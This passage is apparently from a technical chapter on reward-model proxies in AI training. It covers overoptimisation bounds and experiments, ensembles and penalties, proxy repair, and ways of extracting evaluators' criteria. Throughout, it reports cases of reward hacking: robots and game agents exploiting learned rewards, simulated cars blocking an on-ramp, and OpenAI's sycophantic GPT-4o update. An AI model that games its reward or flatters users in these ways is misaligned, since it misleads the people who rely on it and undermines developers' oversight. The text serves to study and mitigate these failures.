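The tests described so far use cases that a researcher chose or an existing system produced. Once a developer rewards a system for high proxy scores, the system shifts towards cases that the proxy scores highly, which may be rare or absent in the data. Optimisation favours the cases that the proxy overrates, so errors too rare to affect accuracy can then dominate the system's behaviour.

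Suppose a proxy scores 99 per cent of cases exactly right and overrates the remaining 1 per cent by 5 units. Its mean absolute error is only 0.05, and a random test of 200 cases has a 13 per cent chance of including none of the overrated ones. But if a policy always produces overrated cases, the proxy is off by 5 units every time.

A general bound connects the two figures. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in the data, $\pi(x)$ its probability under the policy, and $e(x)$ the proxy's error on it. Then

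$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \max_x \frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mu}|e|.$$

Each case contributes $\pi(x)|e(x)|$ to the error under the policy, which is its contribution in the data, $\mu(x)|e(x)|$, multiplied by the ratio $\pi(x)/\mu(x)$. Replacing every ratio with the largest one cannot lower the total, which gives the bound. In the example the largest ratio is $1/0.01 = 100$, so the bound is $100 \times 0.05 = 5$, which equals the error under the policy.

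The bound is useful when the policy stays close to the source of the data. In *best-of-n* sampling, a system generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so with $n = 16$ the average error can't exceed $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$. If the overrated answers always win, the average error is 0.74, because 15 per cent of batches of 16 contain at least one of them.

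Reinforcement learning usually makes the bound useless. If training raises the probability of each of the 500 words in an answer by 5 per cent, the answer becomes about 40 billion times as likely. If the policy produces something that could never have appeared in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### The running example under optimisation

The running example shows how much the wrong weights can cost. Assume that the system can spend its effort on making answers more correct or on making them longer. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the improvements in correctness and length, with

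$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1.$$

Full effort on one of them gains one unit of it, and an even split gains 0.71 units of each. For a proxy with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the highest score lies in the direction of the weights, where the gain in correctness is

$$x_1 = \frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}.$$

The table compares this with best-of-n sampling from the original answers, assuming normal distributions. Each percentage is the share of the best attainable gain in correctness that the proxy achieves.

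| Proxy | Choosing among existing answers | Trading correctness against length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 100% | 100% |
| Equal weights | 97% | 71% |
| Length only | 90% | 0% |

When the system only chooses among existing answers, even the length-only proxy achieves 90 per cent of the best gain, because length correlates at 0.9 with correctness. This correlation no longer helps once the system can lengthen an answer without making it more correct.

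Small errors in the weights do much less harm. Optimising against weights of 0.68 for correctness and 0.23 for length, which fit the ratings almost as well as the best ones, still achieves 95 per cent of the attainable correctness. Using weights of 1.09 and −0.23 achieves 98 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know how the proxy's errors affect the optimum, which the size of the feasible set alone doesn't show.

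### The overoptimisation experiment of 2022

Measuring this effect requires a true score to compare with the proxy's, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The researchers used 90 per cent of these comparisons to fit proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

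At first the proxy score and the gold score both rose. With further optimisation the gold score peaked and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original one, which is the average logarithm of the ratio $\pi(x)/\mu(x)$ over the answers that the new policy produces. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, they fitted the gold score by

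$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and disappears when $d = 5$.

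The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted only after all the results were in. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher when answers were optimised against them. Proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

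Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed, selecting for high proxy scores selects partly for noise, but the true score keeps rising. With a variance of 1 in the true score and 0.25 in the noise, the true score rises by 80 per cent of any gain in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to cases outside the proxy's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality.

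The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its source of labels. If evaluators choose answers that merely appear to match their intentions, optimisation can exploit that error too, but the experiment cannot measure this because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The gold model and the proxies also had similar architectures, so they may have shared errors that a human would have noticed.

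*Direct alignment* methods train the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but they also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence that the score rises and then falls than it is for the exact formula.

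### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they could not describe the relation by a simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true scores vary independently from answer to answer with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gain over the original policy is at most

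$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers relevant to a given question. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the others. Even with a perfect ranking of those $2M$ answers, the developer could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as their number grows. If $p$ is 1, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent.

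To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data $M$, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per question. This peak score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The practical advice is to let the divergence grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence.

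The theory explains a ceiling on the true score better than a fall in it. In its main construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each true score given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true score. The expected true score can therefore fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about some answers, as the length-only proxy is. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a language model against the proxies. They tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates reinforcement learning.

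### Ensembles and penalties

One defence is to fit several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. If five models give an answer scores of 5, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the average is 1.6 but the lowest score is 0. A system trained on the lowest score gains nothing from an error that only one model makes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested this kind of cautious scoring in a setting like Gao's. In best-of-n sampling, cautious scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimisation, but preventing overoptimisation also required a small penalty on divergence.

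An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some forms of exploitation survived because every member made similar errors. In the running example, five models that all use length as a substitute for correctness would agree on a long wrong answer, and their agreement would make the score look reliable.

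The usual penalty subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the KL divergence from the proxy's score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $\pi_0$ the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

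A small divergence also doesn't rule out large errors, because the divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, while the bound on the proxy's error depends on the largest ratio. The policy that always produced the overrated 1 per cent has a divergence of 4.6, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. A policy could raise the frequency of one-in-a-million answers to 10 per cent and have a divergence of about 1.1, roughly that of choosing the best of seven.

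Another option is to penalise a known bias, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate without preventing overoptimisation, and may have made overoptimisation worse. The system can also still exploit cues other than length.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A proxy can also fail by giving the system too little to learn from. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, make an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If one reward model scores three answers 0, 0.5 and 1 and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, both rank the answers in the same order, so they are equally accurate. But the second model's scores have a variance 2,500 times smaller, so its training signal is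 much weaker.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance in the reward model's scores across answers the system is likely to give, averaged over the training questions. If $V$ is 2,500 times smaller and everything else is equal, this limit is about 14 times as high. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower to train on than an inaccurate one whose scores vary more.

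To test this, the researchers used a gold model to relabel a public dataset and fitted five reward models to different mixtures of data. Some mixtures contained mostly answers from the language model they planned to train, and others mostly answers from elsewhere. A sixth reward model ranked all answers exactly as the gold model did, but with its scores squeezed together. They put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows how well different properties of the six reward models predicted the improvement in the gold score after one pass through the training questions.

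| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. With only six reward models, the squeezed one strongly influences the result, and Razin and colleagues say the relation can differ for other sets of models. They also found that training on some inaccurate proxies at first raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. In longer runs, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

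The best reward model also depends on the system a developer wants to train, because a reward model's scores can vary widely over one system's answers and hardly at all over another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the gold score didn't rise comparably. Higher variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right. Variance doesn't matter in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

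### Errors that help

An error can even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this with an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. Suppose that the system initially gives the excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 30 per cent and bad ones otherwise. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards an answer equals its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average:

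- For the mediocre answer, the push is $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$.
- For the excellent answer, it is $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$.

The system therefore moves towards the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly, and the excellent answer may become rarer at first. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

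A similar problem can arise with partial credit. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues asked a small language model to meet two requirements in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only when an answer met both could teach it both. The pattern had exceptions, and both methods worked well when the two requirements were about equally easy at the start.

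Shang and colleagues also qualify the argument about rare errors. In their model, errors on answers that the system is unlikely to give have little effect for a limited training time, because the push towards an answer depends on its probability. An overrated answer that the system almost never produces may therefore stay rare. But if the features describing each answer have a length of at most 1, the errors must start out ten times rarer for this guarantee to last another 0.23 units of training time.

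These results suggest that a measure of accuracy should ignore harmless mistakes. Shang and colleagues tested this by ignoring a wrong ranking if the proxy scored all the worse answers below the system's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer still has to train the system and examine its behaviour to find out what effect a reward model will have.

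### Means treated as ends

Some errors arise even when the proxy predicts every comparison perfectly. People often approve of a step because of what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when a reward model rewards the step for its own sake.

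Their example has three states. The system starts in a waiting state, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. It then reaches a preparatory state, where it can stay or move on to the goal. After the goal it returns to waiting. Suppose each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with probability 5 per cent, and the evaluator values the waiting, preparatory and goal states at 0, −1 and 20. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.86 per step. The worst stays in the preparatory state for ever and earns −1 per step.

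Now suppose that the evaluator compares single steps from the same situation and takes into account everything she expects to follow. Both options share the same starting point, so her choice depends only on the long-term value of the two situations they lead to. The standard method assumes that she compares immediate rewards. It therefore records the long-term values as rewards, up to a constant:

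| Situation | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 17.3 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.1 |

The fitted reward reproduces her choice probabilities exactly, so the residual shows no sign of a problem. But a system that optimises the fitted reward will stay in the preparatory state, because staying earns 17.3 per step under that reward and moving on earns an average of only 1.7. This is the worst possible policy under the true reward. A much smaller mistake would cause the same behaviour. If the fitted reward were correct except that it assigned preparation a value of 1 instead of −1, staying would earn 1 per step and moving on would earn an average of 0.95.

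Potential shaping also rewards the system for reaching promising situations, but it subtracts that reward when the system leaves. Without discounting, the system therefore gets no extra reward for staying in place. The fitted reward in this example adds the full value at every step and never subtracts it. If the evaluator compares longer stretches of behaviour, the fitted reward becomes a mixture of immediate reward and long-term value, and this mixture can still be harmful.

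Marklund and colleagues describe a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It needed the key to complete the level, but completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward. Their proof that single-step comparisons turn long-term values into rewards also applies to other environments, but their proof that this leads to the worst policy covers only the three-state example. They expect similar failures wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a useful step towards it is easy to repeat.

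### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The update had reached users by 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025).

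According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is useful evidence that an answer helped, but people may also give one because the answer agrees with them. A system optimised for these ratings can therefore learn to agree with users more without becoming more helpful.

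The standard checks had not revealed the problem. The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The company's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes, so the case is better evidence that the checks were inadequate than that any one signal was to blame.

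### Repairing a proxy

A developer can look for errors by asking evaluators about the behaviour that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this over $k$ rounds, with the same total distance $d$ divided among them and a new reward model fitted before each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ under their formula for reinforcement learning. They didn't test this extrapolation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

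Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written and add a learned correction:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask the evaluator to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system or one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
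3. Fit the correction to all the preferences collected so far.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward function.

The comparisons alone don't determine how to correct the proxy. If the proxy scores the trained policy's behaviour at 5 and the reference behaviour at 2, but the evaluator prefers the reference behaviour, the proxy could be corrected by lowering the 5 or raising the 2. The method favours lowering the 5, because a system trained on the proxy is likely to have found something that the proxy overrates. It also discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with the evaluator. Both restrictions weaken over time, in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

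Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks whose proxies had known flaws. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded a high average speed, so automated cars blocked a motorway on-ramp to stop other cars from joining. In the insulin-treatment task, the proxy gave low costs more weight than the patient's health. By the end of each experiment, the policies from the repaired proxies matched or outperformed those from every alternative, including learning a reward function from scratch. They also outperformed the reference policies in all four tasks.

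One alternative was to train on the original proxy and penalise the system for visiting different situations from the reference policy. This penalty works best when the reference policy is already good, because it keeps the system close to that policy. The repair method uses the reference policy only for comparison, and it still did well when that policy was randomly initialised.

The experiments used preferences simulated from the true reward with Bradley–Terry noise. A real evaluator might approve of the exploit or fail to notice it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free preferences over every relevant pair of trajectories.

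Training for longer on the repaired proxy left performance unchanged or improved it in the traffic task and a task about pandemic restrictions. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated once training went beyond the amount used during the repair. A developer who plans to optimise harder would therefore have to collect new comparisons on the resulting behaviour.

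## Which features the proxy uses, and whether the evaluator endorses them

A developer who finds that a proxy rewards long answers doesn't yet know how the evaluator treats length. The evaluator may want long answers, mistake length for care, or ignore length altogether, as in the running example. The developer first has to find out which features change the proxy's score, and can then ask the evaluator whether they should.

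### Changing one feature at a time

In a weighted sum, the weights show what moves the score. A neural reward model has no list of cues, so the developer has to take an answer, change one feature and compare the scores before and after. Comparing long and short answers from the original data doesn't isolate the effect of length, because in the running example, answers that are one standard deviation longer are also 0.9 standard deviations more correct on average. The table shows how much each proxy's score rises with one extra standard deviation of length.

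| Proxy | Longer answers in the data | Same answer, lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Length only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the data, all three proxies give longer answers higher scores by about the same amount, and only the edit shows that the first proxy does not use length. The test needs no judgments from the evaluator, so a developer can run it on thousands of answers.

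An edit often changes more than the developer intended. Padding an answer, for example, may introduce mistakes. If one extra standard deviation of length also lowers correctness by 0.2, the score from a proxy that uses only correctness falls by 0.2 points, and the proxy seems to penalise length. Someone should check the correctness of both versions without knowing which is the original. A language model that does the editing may also change the vocabulary or tone. To measure this side effect, the developer can ask the same model to rewrite the answer at its original length. If the longer version gains 0.6 points and the same-length version gains 0.2, length accounts for 0.4 points, provided that both rewrites have the same side effects.

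Some features can't change alone even in principle. A longer answer has to contain more of something, such as examples, caveats or repetition. A proxy may give higher scores for examples but lower scores for repetition, so the developer should test each kind of addition separately. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If adding a numbered list raises a recipe's score by 1 point and lowers a condolence letter's score by 1 point, the average effect over equal numbers of both is zero.

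### The right feature in the wrong form

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks to examine what learned rewards depend on. For each task, they generated preferences from a known true reward, fitted a neural reward model to 52,326 comparisons, and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

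| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have depended on the distance. Almost all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, where the two are the same. If the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 20 but the signed difference is −20, and the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth, where the difference is 0. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

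Tien and colleagues used *gradient saliency maps* to find such errors. These maps show the slope of the score for each input, meaning how much the score would change if that input changed slightly. In the reaching task, the map showed a small reward for the speed of the arm's joints, because fast movement happened to coincide with high reward in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. A small slope can still have a large effect on the score if the system can push the feature far beyond its usual range, so the developer should check the range as well as the slope.

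Removing the inputs that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved the robot's behaviour in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the main error concerned an input that did matter. An evaluator asked whether the spoon's position should affect the score would rightly say yes, so she also needs to know the direction and shape of the effect, and preferably to see a case where it leads to a strange result.

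Leaving out a relevant input caused a different error. Without information about the food, the reward model in the feeding task gave extra weight to the spoon's position and to irrelevant movements of the arm. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The learned reward was at fault, because a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information.

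### Extracting readable criteria

Edits test only the features that somebody thought of. Other methods search the preference data for criteria and put them into words. The aim of Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, is a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the evaluators' choices. They call the list a constitution, after a training method in which an AI system gives feedback according to written principles. Their procedure has five steps:

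1. A language model looks at each comparison and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the comparisons and records which answer it favours, if any.
5. The program discards principles that hinder the reconstruction or rarely apply, and keeps the best of the rest.

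Such a list is hard to test because a language model can already predict what people usually like. On AlpacaEval, a public dataset of human choices, GPT-4o reproduced the choices about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. With a constitution drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of new reversed labels, compared with 27 per cent when it chose the answer it rated best. In a larger test the figures were 61 and 34 per cent.

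The constitution captured some, but not all, of the information in the labels. Flipping the choices of an annotator that agrees with 27 per cent of the reversed labels would have produced 73 per cent agreement, which is better than following the constitution did. The result also depended on which model applied the principles, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

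In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each item by a few active features from a larger set. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. The autoencoder then describes the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature after looking at five pairs in which it is strong, and a second model checks the name on 300 further pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the evaluators' choices, holding the difference in length constant.

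Across seven datasets, these readable features predicted choices with an average *AUC* of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of winning to an answer that won than to one that lost, so guessing would score 0.5. The features therefore provided about two thirds of the reward model's average improvement over guessing.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons evaluators had written for 5,000 choices. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of the explanations matched at least one active feature, while 33.3 per cent matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. This is evidence that the features often capture something evaluators have in mind. But the high rate for random features suggests that many explanations and feature names are broad enough to match by chance.

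A readable summary is also a fitted proxy and has the same ambiguities. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well and that the original evaluators may not have used any of the principles. The search can also find only features that its inputs represent. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representation of the text probably doesn't capture correctness. A method that could detect length but not correctness would report that the evaluator in the running example prefers long answers, and its predictions would support that claim.

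A feature's label can also be misleading. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model in which each readable feature has a weight in the score. One feature with a positive weight is labeled as relating to guidance and support, but two of its three sample texts are friendly closing remarks, one telling the reader to take care. The feature may respond to real help or to a polite ending, and an evaluator might endorse only the first. A developer could test which it is by deleting the closing remarks and checking whether the feature still responds.

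### Length, style and agreement

Before 2025, researchers had found that evaluators often prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the overly long answer on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote between the answers of two AI systems) and PRISM (a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects). Where the principle applied, it matched 52, 57 and 58 per cent of choices respectively. These figures don't separate a liking for length from a liking for the information that longer answers often contain. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 73, 62 and 72 per cent of choices on the same datasets, but applied to far fewer pairs. Findeis and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which evaluators sometimes favoured an assertive tone or correct grammar over truth.

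Movva and colleagues hold length constant to show the effect of style more clearly. The table shows, in percentage points, how much an answer's predicted chance of winning changed when it had a given feature. Community Alignment and HH-RLHF are public collections of people's preferences between AI systems' answers, and LMArena is the later name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
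|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

Formatting had a fairly consistent effect, but many other features had effects that differed in direction between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers with a critical stance, while the evaluators in Community Alignment disliked them. There is therefore no single human preference for style that a developer could subtract from every reward model.

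Movva and colleagues describe the critical stance as the opposite of sycophancy, but an answer can criticise a policy and still agree with a user who dislikes it. A better way to test the effect of agreement is to keep the answer fixed and change the user's opinion. Suppose an answer predicts that a new tax will raise prices. If a reward model gives it 2.0 when the user expects higher prices and 1.4 when the user expects lower ones, the answer scores 0.6 points higher when it agrees with the user. The answer is the same in both cases, so its length and style can't explain the difference.

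Most of this evidence concerns the preference data, and a reward model fitted to the data may not learn the same tendencies. On LMArena, evaluators often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. To test directly whether this preference affects a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and fitted a new model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 46 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the base model and 25 per cent for guessing. Its performance on other subjects hardly changed.

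Evaluators in Community Alignment disliked responses that mentioned sustainability, and this case shows why the developer still has to consult the evaluators. About 75 per cent of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so they are unlikely to have been hostile to environmental concerns in general. Movva and colleagues found in the examples that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. The evaluators probably objected to the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

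### Stated and fitted weights

The obvious way to learn whether an evaluator endorses a criterion is to ask which criteria she uses. Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. The judges said the procedure was satisfactory, even those who believed their real method was more complicated than a weighted sum.

Of the two judges who rated intelligence, Judge 18 distributed the points in a way similar to the fitted model's weights. Judge 15's points differed more, especially on three of the nine cues. Yet Judge 15 was the one whose ratings a weighted sum predicted almost perfectly. Apparently, people can follow a simple rule very consistently without being able to describe it well.

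Psychologist D gave a detailed account of rating sociability, in which four of the scales counted only in pairs. A model based on this account correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Even the 0.88 overstates how well D understood the ratings, because D supplied only the form of the model and the weights were fitted by least squares. Hoffman reported that D's own weights would have reproduced the ratings less well, and that D had overestimated the importance of both pairs. He suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from one person.

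Stated and fitted weights can differ even when the evaluator reports her weights accurately. Hoffman compared the points with relative weights, which depend on how the cues vary. The evaluator who always computes $2X+Y$ could accurately assign the two cues 67 and 33 points, but with independent cues the relative weights are 80 and 20 per cent, so she would seem to be wrong by 13 points.

It is better to score cases with the stated weights and check how well the scores predict the evaluator's judgments. This test also depends on the choice of cases. Suppose the evaluator in the running example says that correctness deserves 75 points and length 25. In the original answers, a score with these weights correlates with her ratings at 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 for correctness alone. In answers where length and correctness are independent, the correlation for her stated weights falls to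 0.85, which makes the mistake in them easier to detect.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can accurately report which features drive their judgments. Judge 18's points and many of the written explanations in Community Alignment agreed with the fitted models. But the London magistrates in Dhami's study didn't mention the extra-legal cues that predicted their decisions, and Movva and colleagues cite older psychological research finding that people struggle to describe their own reasoning. People may also leave out a criterion because it embarrasses them. Such omissions are a risk for the approach in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, which asks people which features matter as well as which example they prefer. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method may infer that its weight is unimportant to them. That is sensible for mushrooms, but it would be unsafe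 to infer from a magistrate's silence that a defendant's background had no influence.

### Letting evaluators correct the model

Evaluators who can't describe their rule may still recognise a good or bad description of it. The US Air Force tried a version of this decades ago, and Joe Ward, one of the researchers, explains the method in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*. In *policy capturing*, a researcher fits a model to a judge's decisions. The alternative is *policy specifying*, where the judge reviews a model's outputs and the researcher revises the model until they look right to the judge. Ward found that this made it easier for judges to express rules in which the effect of one cue depends on another.

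The evaluator's approval is only as informative as the cases she is shown. If they all come from the running example's original data, she could approve the equal-weight proxy because it ranks most pairs as she would. The developer should include cases in which the proxy's unusual features decide the outcome.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people edit the model's conclusions in plain language. A language model first proposes reasons for choosing each option in a set of examples and condenses them into ten or so named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each choice, the participant sees what the model would infer, for instance that they love emotional films. They can then remove the statement or change it to another level, such as "indifferent". The model chooses its weights $\theta$ to minimise

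$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the participant's choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the participant's edits. If $\mu$ is zero, the edits have no effect. As $\mu$ grows, the fitted weights depend more on the edits and less on the choices.

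In preregistered experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the edits improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves and considered the predictions more accurate. This is evidence that people know something about their preferences that their choices don't reveal. It is weaker evidence that they recognised a rule they already had, because reading statements about themselves may have influenced their later choices.

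The participants could also approve only what the dimensions described. The dimensions covered roughly 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options in the numerical representation for films and moral dilemmas, and only 6 per cent for language models' answers. An ordinary reward model can use all the remaining variation, though much of it may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, so a person's approval of a short profile wouldn't extend to such a model.

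### Separating values from errors

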